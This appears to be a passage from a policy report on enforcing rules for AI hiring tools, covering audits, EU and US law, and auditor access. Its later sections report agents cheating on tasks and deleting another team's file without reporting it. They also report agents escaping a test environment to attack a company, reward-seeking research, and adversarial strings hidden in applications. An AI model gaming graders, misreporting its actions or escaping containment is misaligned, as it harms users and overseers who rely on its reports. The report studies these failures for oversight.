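The agency has since become much more aggressive, though not visibly about hiring tools. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), became commissioner around the start of 2026. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) reports an authorised staff of 561, the most in the agency's history, although only 409 people were then working there. The results it lists include $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay and $1.5 million from fast-food franchisees over workers' schedules, but no case under Local Law 144.

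In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described his strategy for AI as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's power to challenge technology companies. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that DCWP now has a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the failures people can report and links to an online form, but its guidance dates from 2023.

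Other changes are at an early stage. A bill described in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) would create an office inside DCWP to receive complaints about AI and recommend action. The council's committee on consumer and worker protection was considering it in June. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

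The council has also legislated for the city's own use of AI. New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025) describes a package that creates an independent office to audit city agencies' tools and investigate public complaints. The office will need a way to find tools that agencies don't report. A state audit reported by City & State (2026) criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their AI systems. Local Law 144 has much the same weakness, because it lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

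### When does it pay to ignore the law?

*Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the maximum assumes one violation at the top rate every day. (The law does not specify whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts separately, so the ceiling could be higher.) If an employer has a 1% chance of being caught and fined that amount, its expected penalty is

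0.01 × $547,500 = $5,475.

An audit can cost less than that. In *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, Langley (2026) says that his own firm charges $1,950 to audit one tool, and that complex work by large firms commonly reaches the low-to-mid five figures. Even at a 1% chance of detection, an employer with one simple tool would therefore save money by complying, but an employer facing a $30,000 audit would not.

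The price of the audit is only part of the cost of complying, because a bad result can help someone sue. If publishing a low impact ratio adds two percentage points to the chance of a discrimination claim that would cost the employer $500,000, the expected cost is $10,000, five times the price of the cheap audit.

The fine is also likely to be smaller than the maximum. An agency that prefers education to punishment might fine an employer for 30 days, which comes to $45,000 at the top rate. The table shows how high the chance of detection must be for complying to be cheaper than not complying. The legal costs and the 30-day fine are assumptions.

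| Employer | Yearly cost of complying | Chance of detection needed, full-year fine | Chance needed, 30-day fine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One simple tool, good result | $1,950 | 0.4% | 4% |
| One simple tool, bad result | $11,950 | 2.2% | 27% |
| Complex tools, good result | $30,000 | 5.5% | 67% |

The middle row is the most troubling because, when two employers use the same software and auditor, the one whose tool treats groups unequally has more to lose by publishing its audit. If employers act on this incentive, the public will mostly see good audits, which is what the students found.

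Some employers comply without calculating like this, because their lawyers insist or because they think it right, and bad publicity also costs money. But the arithmetic shows why the city's refusal to look for violations without a complaint is so damaging. If DCWP checked one in 20 employers at random each year, and could establish which tools they used and how, the 5% chance of detection would make both employers with simple tools better off complying under a full-year fine. Under a 30-day fine, only the one with a good result would be better off complying.

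*Null Compliance* reports that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. If the auditors are right, DCWP could run random checks without a new law.

### Why the EU postponed its duties

The European Union has written much broader duties for deployers but has not yet enforced them for hiring tools. The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU published amendments that postponed them to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the deployer's duties, such as oversight and notices to applicants, as well as the provider's.

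The European Union gave two main reasons for the amendments in their preamble. The technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. The EU also maintained in the preamble that the changes do not reduce the intended protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

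That is hard to accept for anyone who applies for a job during the 16-month delay. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, was among many organisations that opposed the package after the European Commission proposed it in November 2025. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, also expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

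The case for delay is stronger for providers than for deployers. A provider can reasonably object to redesigning its logging software before it knows what the standard will require. An employer that uses hiring software doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that the software ranks them, or to give a trained recruiter the authority to overrule it. Some of the deployer's other duties depend on the provider, since an employer cannot follow instructions that the provider has not written. The EU could have postponed only the duties that depend on the provider.

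The delay also has a lasting effect, because tools already on the market when the rules begin to apply may stay outside them, and providers now have 16 more months to sell such tools. Firms that were slow to prepare gained an advantage over competitors that had already paid to be ready for August 2026. The same amendments softened the duty to make staff literate in AI.

### American states

Colorado's experience has been similar. Its 2024 AI Act, the best-known American law on deployers, required those deploying high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the impact of their systems, notify people and offer an appeal against harmful decisions. The legislature postponed the starting date from February to June 2026. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a federal judge then halted enforcement on 27 April, before the law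 had taken effect, until the court could decide on a preliminary injunction in a case brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. A state working group had unanimously backed a revised framework the month before.

Narrower laws have fared better. Changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and forbid them to use it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A Texas law that took effect on the same day forbids using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove a breach. Epstein Becker Green's *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026) explains that California's privacy regulations on automated decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal will apply from 1 January 2027.

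New York State has partly closed the largest gap in the city's law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a change to state discrimination law. Under the change, an employer may have to show that a practice with unequal results is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory alternative would serve. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.40 can still comply with Local Law 144 but may have to defend the tool under state law.

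At the federal level, by contrast, the Trump administration is attacking the legal rule against practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, according to Burrows (2026) in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows has a stake in the rule, having chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that used to pursue such cases. The claim still matters because Local Law 144 was designed on the assumption that someone else would act on bad audit results, and the EEOC was the obvious candidate.

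### Penalties that deployers have actually paid

Nearly all the penalties on deployers so far have come from older laws. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The same year, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Levine ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time, which helps explain why he now prefers to enforce existing laws in New York.

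In 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, over claims that included unfair automated lending decisions. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement with a company whose AI-generated job advertisements had excluded people by citizenship status. The law firm Duane Morris, commenting on a settlement of this kind, writes that employers are responsible for their hiring communications whether people or software draft them.

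European regulators have relied on data protection law. The Dutch regulator fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million. In 2021, Italy's regulator fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.6 million and €2.5 million, partly over the algorithms that managed their riders.

In these cases, unlike under Local Law 144, the regulator acted against what the organisation did to people rather than against a missing document. This makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the penalty by redefining its tool, but somebody had to discover the harm first. iTutorGroup's rule came to light after a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and no other changes, and got an interview. That kind of test would not expose a tool that only ranks older people somewhat lower.

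American courts may extend liability to providers as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court has allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which makes screening software. A second case, against the provider Eightfold, tests whether applicant scores fall under the law on consumer reports, which gives people rights to see and correct their credit files. Neither court has yet decided who must pay.

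### Ethics washing

When enforcement is weak, critics suspect that organisations adopt principles to avoid regulation, a practice they call ethics washing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, made this charge about the group's work in 2019. He complained that the group had few ethicists and many people from industry, and that its "red lines" for unacceptable uses had disappeared from the text.

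The EU later passed the AI Act, which bans several uses outright. This counts partly against him, because it shows that the guidelines did not prevent regulation. They may have delayed it or shaped it to suit industry, but that is difficult to test, since nobody knows what the EU would have done without them.

The charge is strongest where a company publishes principles and lobbies against laws that would enforce them. The absence of penalties is weaker evidence. The Dumfries House Principles, for instance, have no means of enforcement, and the companies that contributed to them may benefit from looking responsible, but that does not show they contributed for that reason. Whether anything changes matters more than the motive, and outsiders can at least try to measure change.

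### A model of proxy compliance

Firms can also end up doing too little without intending to deceive. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses game theory to explain how. In its model, a provider chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into reducing harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of auditability, such as a set of documents or a certificate. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can punish the provider for harm only if there is evidence.

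The provider meets only the minimum requirement for openness, because further openness costs money and helps the regulator punish it. How much it does to reduce harm depends on its chance of being caught. That chance depends partly on monitoring by the deployer, but a deployer that has built the tool into all its hiring systems gains little from monitoring it, because it can't credibly threaten to leave even if it finds a fault. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the provider satisfies the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

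In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 minus the provider's effort, e. The minimum auditability is 0.2, m is the deployer's monitoring, s is the cost of switching to another provider, and Δ is the extra exposure created by independent audits. With the other values set to 1, the two firms' choices satisfy

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6

m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + s).

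The second equation shows the effect of lock-in. As s rises, m falls, and the first equation then gives a lower e.

| Situation | Switching cost (s) | Independent audits (Δ) | Monitoring (m) | Provider's effort (e) | Chance of harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard to switch, no independent audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
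| Easier to switch, with independent audits | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0% |

The provider passes the same visible test in all three rows, so a buyer who looked only at its documents could not tell the three cases apart. Making it easier to switch reduces the harm somewhat, but independent audits account for most of the reduction. With these numbers, audits would eliminate the harm even if switching stayed hard, and a Δ of about 0.42 would be enough.

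The zero in the last row follows from the assumption that preventing harm is cheap, and is not a forecast. Burnat and Davidson chose the values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real companies. Their provider also cares only about sales, costs and penalties, whereas real providers employ people who would be ashamed to sell a discriminatory tool.

Local Law 144 partly fits the model, because the required audit measures something visible and employers can publish it without changing whom they select. But the model also assumes that nobody adopts a system that fails the minimum standard. In New York, most employers in the student survey published nothing, and the law let them decide that the standard did not apply to them. A city therefore has to settle who is covered before it can get even proxy compliance.

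### The case for voluntary rules

Since binding rules have produced so little enforcement, voluntary ones deserve serious consideration. Their first advantage is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the Act's rules for hiring tools will not apply until December 2027. A professional body or a company can adopt a rule in months and start using it the next day.

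Voluntary policies are also easier to correct than laws. Local Law 144 requires tests by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. Changing that would take another law, while an employer with a voluntary policy could add age to its next audit. The employer could drop the test if it proved misleading, and other employers could learn from the attempt. They can learn from it only if organisations publish their failures, which organisations have little reason to do when a failure could be used against them in court.

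The best argument for voluntary standards is that courts, legislators and buyers later give them force. Colorado's act offered a defence to organisations that followed NIST's risk management framework, and the Texas law has a similar provision. Burnat and Davidson, who are not enthusiastic about voluntary rules, say NIST's guidance on generative AI is now the benchmark for judging risk management in practice. A lawyer trying to show that an employer was careless can ask why it ignored a standard its competitors followed.

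The four-fifths rule has had this kind of influence for decades. Local Law 144 doesn't require any tool to meet it, but employers and providers still aim for a ratio of 0.8 because they expect regulators and courts to look at it.

Promises with no prospect of enforcement have a poorer record. Burnat and Davidson cite research finding that many leading AI companies only partly kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, and that some of their reporting resembled marketing.

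Voluntary rules work best where a bad tool also harms the organisation that follows them. An employer whose software overlooks good accountants loses them, so it has a reason to demand better tests from the provider. It has much less reason to check whether the software treats older applicants unfairly, especially if the provider can supply plenty of qualified younger ones and a court might see the test results.

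## Do the frameworks treat the AI system as a black box, and does it matter?

Critics complain that many frameworks for the use of AI regulate the people around the system and treat the system itself as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. For example, the audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for hiring software only compares selection rates, so even perfect enforcement would not require anyone to look inside the software.

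The complaint that the frameworks treat the AI system as a black box combines three criticisms, which apply to different frameworks. The first is that the rules cover inputs, outputs and human conduct but not how the system works. The second is that deployers are required to give explanations when only the provider has the evidence for them. The third is that the rules are written for a passive tool with stable behaviour, so nobody is required to find out what goals the system learned in training.

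| Framework | Examination of the system's workings | Provider's evidence for the deployer | Check on the model's tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles | "Transparent by design", with no test | None | "Honest by design", with no test |
| Local Law 144 | None | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None, since it covers management | Whatever the organisation arranges | Only if the organisation lists them as a risk |
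| M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | Only if the provider shares code or data | Test results | Tests and monitoring of performance |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | Provider's technical documents | Instructions and some logs | Accuracy, but not what the model has learned to pursue |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Documents and evaluations | Partial | Yes, under a voluntary code |

The Dumfries House Principles do include qualities of the system itself, but nobody has said how to test for them. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that people could later quote the principles back at the companies. A company whose model turned out to cheat would be an obvious candidate for such criticism.

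### How far inside do the rules reach?

The Association for Computing Machinery deliberately allowed for black boxes in 2017, when it said institutions should be responsible even for algorithms they cannot explain. This gives an employer a good reason to avoid software it can't check, but no way to check it.

The EU AI Act goes much further, requiring the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's general logic, main design choices and training data, and what it is "designed to optimise for". Authorities may inspect the training data and, as a last resort, the source code. Outside assessors, who deal mainly with biometric systems, can obtain the trained model and its parameters if they cannot verify compliance any other way. But the provider of a hiring tool can assess its own compliance, so no outsider has to read its documents unless an authority asks for them.

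### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn by querying a system, examining its internals, and reading documents about how its developer made it. The internals include the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, which are the values it computes while processing an input.

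| Access | What the auditor can do | Example with the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Submit inputs and compare the outputs | Send pairs of applications that differ only in the name |
| Internals | Search efficiently for failures, test what information the model represents, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | Test whether the activations reveal an applicant's age |
| Documents | Inspect the data, code, design decisions and internal test results | Discover that all the training data came from warehouse jobs |

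Queries can show that a fault exists but can't prove that there is none. Suppose an auditor submits n randomly chosen applications and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be 1%, or nine of the 900 applicants. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests. These figures are valid only if the test applications resemble the real ones, and a failure that only a very unusual application triggers might never appear in testing.

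Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot rely on a language model's explanation of its decision, because the stated reasons often differ from the process that produced the answer.

Access to the internals makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output, then use the results to choose changes that lead towards a failure instead of guessing. With language models, this method can find strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of and that make the model misbehave. An applicant might hide such a string in white text to raise their score.

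A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to flatter users' political views. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect examples and look for flattery. An auditor with access to the activations can train a simple program to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't, the chatbot is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently. The same test would work for an applicant's age, although success would prove less than failure, since a model can represent someone's age without using it in the score.

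Documents are probably the most useful addition for a hiring tool. An auditor who knows that the provider trained the tool only on data from warehouse workers can go straight to testing it on accountants. Internal test results show whether the provider sold the tool despite knowing of a fault.

An exercise at Anthropic offers some evidence that access matters. In 2025 four teams tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring system. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of the model for other auditors to practise on, and write that methods from the exercise informed later audits of production models. Four teams are a small sample, and because the successful ones had both the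 weights and the data, the result doesn't show which helped more.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the use of queries in audits. Queries work on any kind of model and measure what the system does, whereas a document may describe what its developer intended. They also carry fewer risks than stronger access does. The paper therefore treats queries as the minimum for any informative audit and examines when an auditor needs more access.

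The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor would be able to answer most questions about a hiring tool with one narrow task by using paired applications, the employer's data and the provider's documents. Access to the weights becomes more valuable as a system's range of tasks grows, because the auditor can use queries to test only a tiny fraction of what the system might do.

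Providers object that access could expose trade secrets. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and describe three safeguards. Auditors could run their tests through a remote interface without copying the weights, work in a secure room at the company, or accept legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Auditors can use secure rooms today, but remote interfaces that are both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit are still a research problem.

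A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if it leads buyers or regulators to trust a system without good reason. An employer should therefore ask what access the auditor had before relying on the result.

### Does the system work at all?

An AI system should be shown to work before anyone examines how it works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that people who write AI principles usually skip this step. Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Transparency and good documentation would not, on their own, have stopped MIDAS from accusing innocent people.

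To find out how such systems fail, Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. They sorted the causes into four groups:

- **Impossible tasks**, such as predicting from someone's face whether they are a criminal.
- **Engineering failures**, including poor design, mistakes in building the system and missing safety features.
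- **Failures after deployment**, when the system meets deliberate attacks or conditions its developer did not anticipate.
- **Communication failures**, in which the provider exaggerates or misdescribes what the product can do.

A provider that sold a tool tested on warehouse workers as suitable for accountants would be guilty of the last.

The list matters because rejecting a broken product doesn't require a difficult weighing of benefits against rights. If a tool can't predict who will be a good accountant, the employer has no reason to use it, whether or not its impact ratio is above 0.8. Raji and colleagues found that audits of hiring tools concentrated on that ratio and rarely mentioned evidence that the predictions were valid. They also criticised the OECD's principles for having no explicit expectation of basic performance. They made exceptions for US guidance on AI in medical devices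 and, in part, for the draft EU AI Act.

Part of this criticism is now out of date. The critics faulted NIST for defining trustworthiness mainly by people's willingness to use a system, but NIST's 2023 framework treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities of trustworthy AI. M-25-21 requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly. AI models have also become far more capable since 2022, so some tasks that older products failed at are now routine. But better models still won't make it possible to judge from someone's face whether they are a criminal.

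General-purpose models pose a newer problem because they have no single intended use to test. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which adopted Raji's categories for such models, notes that representative tests are hard to design and that some faults appear only in real use. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a ranking tool therefore has to do its own testing for that use, because the chatbot's developer may never have considered it.

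### When only the provider has the evidence

A deployer that must explain a decision may need records it has never seen. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot) describes a typical AI-assisted decision as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and people, often controlled by several companies. Business systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. The company that hosts the model may also have replaced it since the decision.

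Each additional company makes the decision harder to reconstruct. Suppose five companies each hold one necessary part of the record, and each has a 90% chance of still having its part a year later. If those chances are independent, the full record survives with a probability of

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

This criticism applies to the ACM's principles and the parts of EU law that require the deployer to explain a decision to the person affected. The Houston school district was in this position when teachers asked about their scores.

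The black-box criticism applies less to the AI Act as a whole. Providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, features that help to explain its output. Providers must also have written agreements with the suppliers of most of their components so that they can get the technical information they need. These rules should help an employer explain the tool in general, but they don't guarantee that the employer will have the evidence about a particular applicant's score. The employer is itself responsible for some of the missing evidence, such as a record of a changed threshold or of the recruiter's reason for a rejection.

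Even expert investigators with a company's cooperation may receive an incomplete record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated using more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and OpenAI redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A job applicant trying to find out why an AI system rejected them would have neither the transcripts nor the staff to analyse them.

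One remedy is to put legal pressure on whoever holds the records. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, revised EU liability law, which treats software as a product, lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. But the law covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so the job applicant can't use it. She would need a similar rule in discrimination law, under which a tribunal could draw conclusions from a provider's silence as well as the employer's.

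### How differently can two models behave?

The charge that frameworks assume a stable, passive tool has become much stronger with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system but defeats the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

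Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. The table uses figures from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
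|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact figures are uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and 25 scenarios can't represent every employer's work. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

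A framework that addresses only the user would impose the same duties whichever model the employer chose, yet the choice of model can matter much more than the reviewer's diligence. Suppose each agent completes 1,000 tasks and cheats as often as it did in the tests, and a reviewer catches 40% of the cheating. She would miss about 5 cases with GPT-6.2 Astra and 377 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If she caught 80%, she would still miss 126 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

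A model's brand is a poor guide to its behaviour. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions of Claude Opus. If a provider replaces the model behind its product, an employer could get very different behaviour without changing anything. The ranking also depends on the hazard. When Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack an agent, Google's newest models were among the most resistant.

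Even the same version can behave differently in different surroundings, which a test of one agent before purchase would miss. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

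Instructions help only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that strict orders reduced cheating on security tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do, so a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test.

This criticism applies most to Local Law 144, because an annual audit relies on the tool behaving much the same for a year. It applies in part to the AI Act's rules for hiring tools. They require monitoring, but the provider documents what it designed the system to optimise, which may not be what the system learned. The criticism applies less to the US Defense Department's principle of governable AI, which at least allows for a system that misbehaves. It also applies less to the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice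 for general-purpose AI, which has developers of the most powerful models assess tendencies such as deception.

### What has training made the model pursue?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A developer could have documented the intended goal honestly and still been wrong about what the program had learned.

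Large models can similarly learn to pursue whatever their grader rewards, rather than what their developers want. Højmark's team calls this reward-seeking. The grader is the person or software that scores a model's answers. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4.

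Ordinary testing has trouble detecting this because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour, as Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In both sets, the grader and the developer preferred different styles of code, but the second set swapped their preferences.

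The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = share using style A when the grader prefers A and the developer prefers B − share using style A when the grader prefers B and the developer prefers A.

If the first copy used style A 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both sets of preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

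The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while sensitivity to the other authorities changed much less. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish the job. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

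The researchers checked the measure on a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat its scoring system. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which is good evidence that the method detects something real. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, and the researchers implanted the beliefs they were testing. The study shows that this kind of training can make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't measure how reward-seeking any product on the market is.

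No employer could have run this study, because the researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, needed unreleased versions of the model and the ability to retrain them. Casper and colleagues class this as access to internals. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. A regulator will therefore need more than a model's score to find out why it scores well.

### Can regulators judge a system by its results?

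Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Drug regulators ask for trials showing that a medicine is safe and effective, but they approve some medicines that work in ways nobody fully understands. By the same reasoning, a hiring tool that predicts performance well and treats groups fairly could be acceptable even if nobody can interpret its weights.

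The comparison with drugs is a strong reply to the charge that frameworks ignore the system's workings, but it also supports stricter rules. Regulators inspect the factories that make a drug and control its ingredients, which is closer to examining an AI system's data and documents than to querying it. An approved tablet also keeps the same formula, while a provider can update a hosted model overnight. And unlike a drug, an AI system can learn to do well in tests without doing what the tests are meant to measure.

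The same argument applies to employees. An employer can't see inside a recruiter's head, so it relies on references, a trial period and supervision. But people know a good deal about what motivates other people, and a recruiter who cheats risks her job. Her faults also affect only one office, while a popular model's faults recur wherever organisations use it. A careful employer wouldn't keep an accountant who cheated on half of her trial tasks, so if AI systems should be treated like staff, someone has to set trial tasks for them too.

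Gray Swan has shown that outsiders can test models by giving them work and recording what they do, and it found large differences between models this way. Frameworks should require someone to run such tests and repeat them after an update. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so buyers would benefit from a second source.

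Judging an AI system by its outputs alone is enough only when somebody can see its mistakes, and the case for doing so weakens the more those mistakes resemble success. A household will notice an unnecessary benefit check, but an AI agent that cheats on a task may appear to have finished it.

### Proving that the approved model made the decision

An auditor may also want to know whether the tested model is the one in use. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them, a deception that came to light in 2015. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) that an AI provider could do something similar.

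In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to check that an organisation followed its own rules. They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. An organisation can instead commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, while keeping the rule secret. One of their examples was the US visa lottery, whose losers can't otherwise tell whether the draw was fair.

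The tool for this is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the hiring case, it could work in three steps. After an auditor approves version 3.2 of the ranking tool, the provider publishes a commitment, a short code that is tied to the weights but doesn't reveal them. When the rejected applicant complains, the provider produces a proof that the committed model gives her application a score of 61. The auditor then runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof. In symbols, the provider proves that it knows secret weights w for which

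C(x, w) = y,

where x is her application, y is her score and C is the calculation that turns one into the other. The proof also has to tie w to the published commitment, or the provider could use different weights.

Proofs for large models are expensive, so a provider might prove only a random sample of its results. If it secretly used another model for m decisions, and the auditor demanded proof for a share α of all decisions, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be

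1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

With a 1% sample and 300 substitutions, the chance of catching at least one is 95%, which would satisfy most regulators. But the chance that the sample includes a particular applicant is only 1%, so she needs a full proof on demand. Scaramuzza and colleagues find zero-knowledge auditing most worthwhile in this situation. They have tested their framework on models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, an image classifier far smaller than the models behind today's agents.

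Similar methods can check fairness without exposing sensitive data. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system in which participants submit encrypted records and anyone can verify measures such as equal selection rates without seeing the model or the data. The system has worked with more than 1,000 participants. It could help European employers that are allowed to use data on ethnicity to look for bias but not to pass it to an outside auditor.

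Cryptography addresses the objection about secrecy better than it addresses the other two. A valid proof shows that the approved model produced the score, but not that the model predicts job performance, that the application reached it with no pages missing, or that the recruiter read anything. A provider could prove that it used the same model on every applicant even if that model discriminates.

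### How much can researchers see inside a model?

People who demand that the black box be opened assume that someone can understand what is inside. Interpretability, the study of a model's internals, has made progress but can't yet fully explain how a large model reaches its decisions. Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have interpretability tools, acknowledged in 2024 that the tools were imperfect and that researchers had not yet solved how to extend thorough analysis from simple tasks to large systems.

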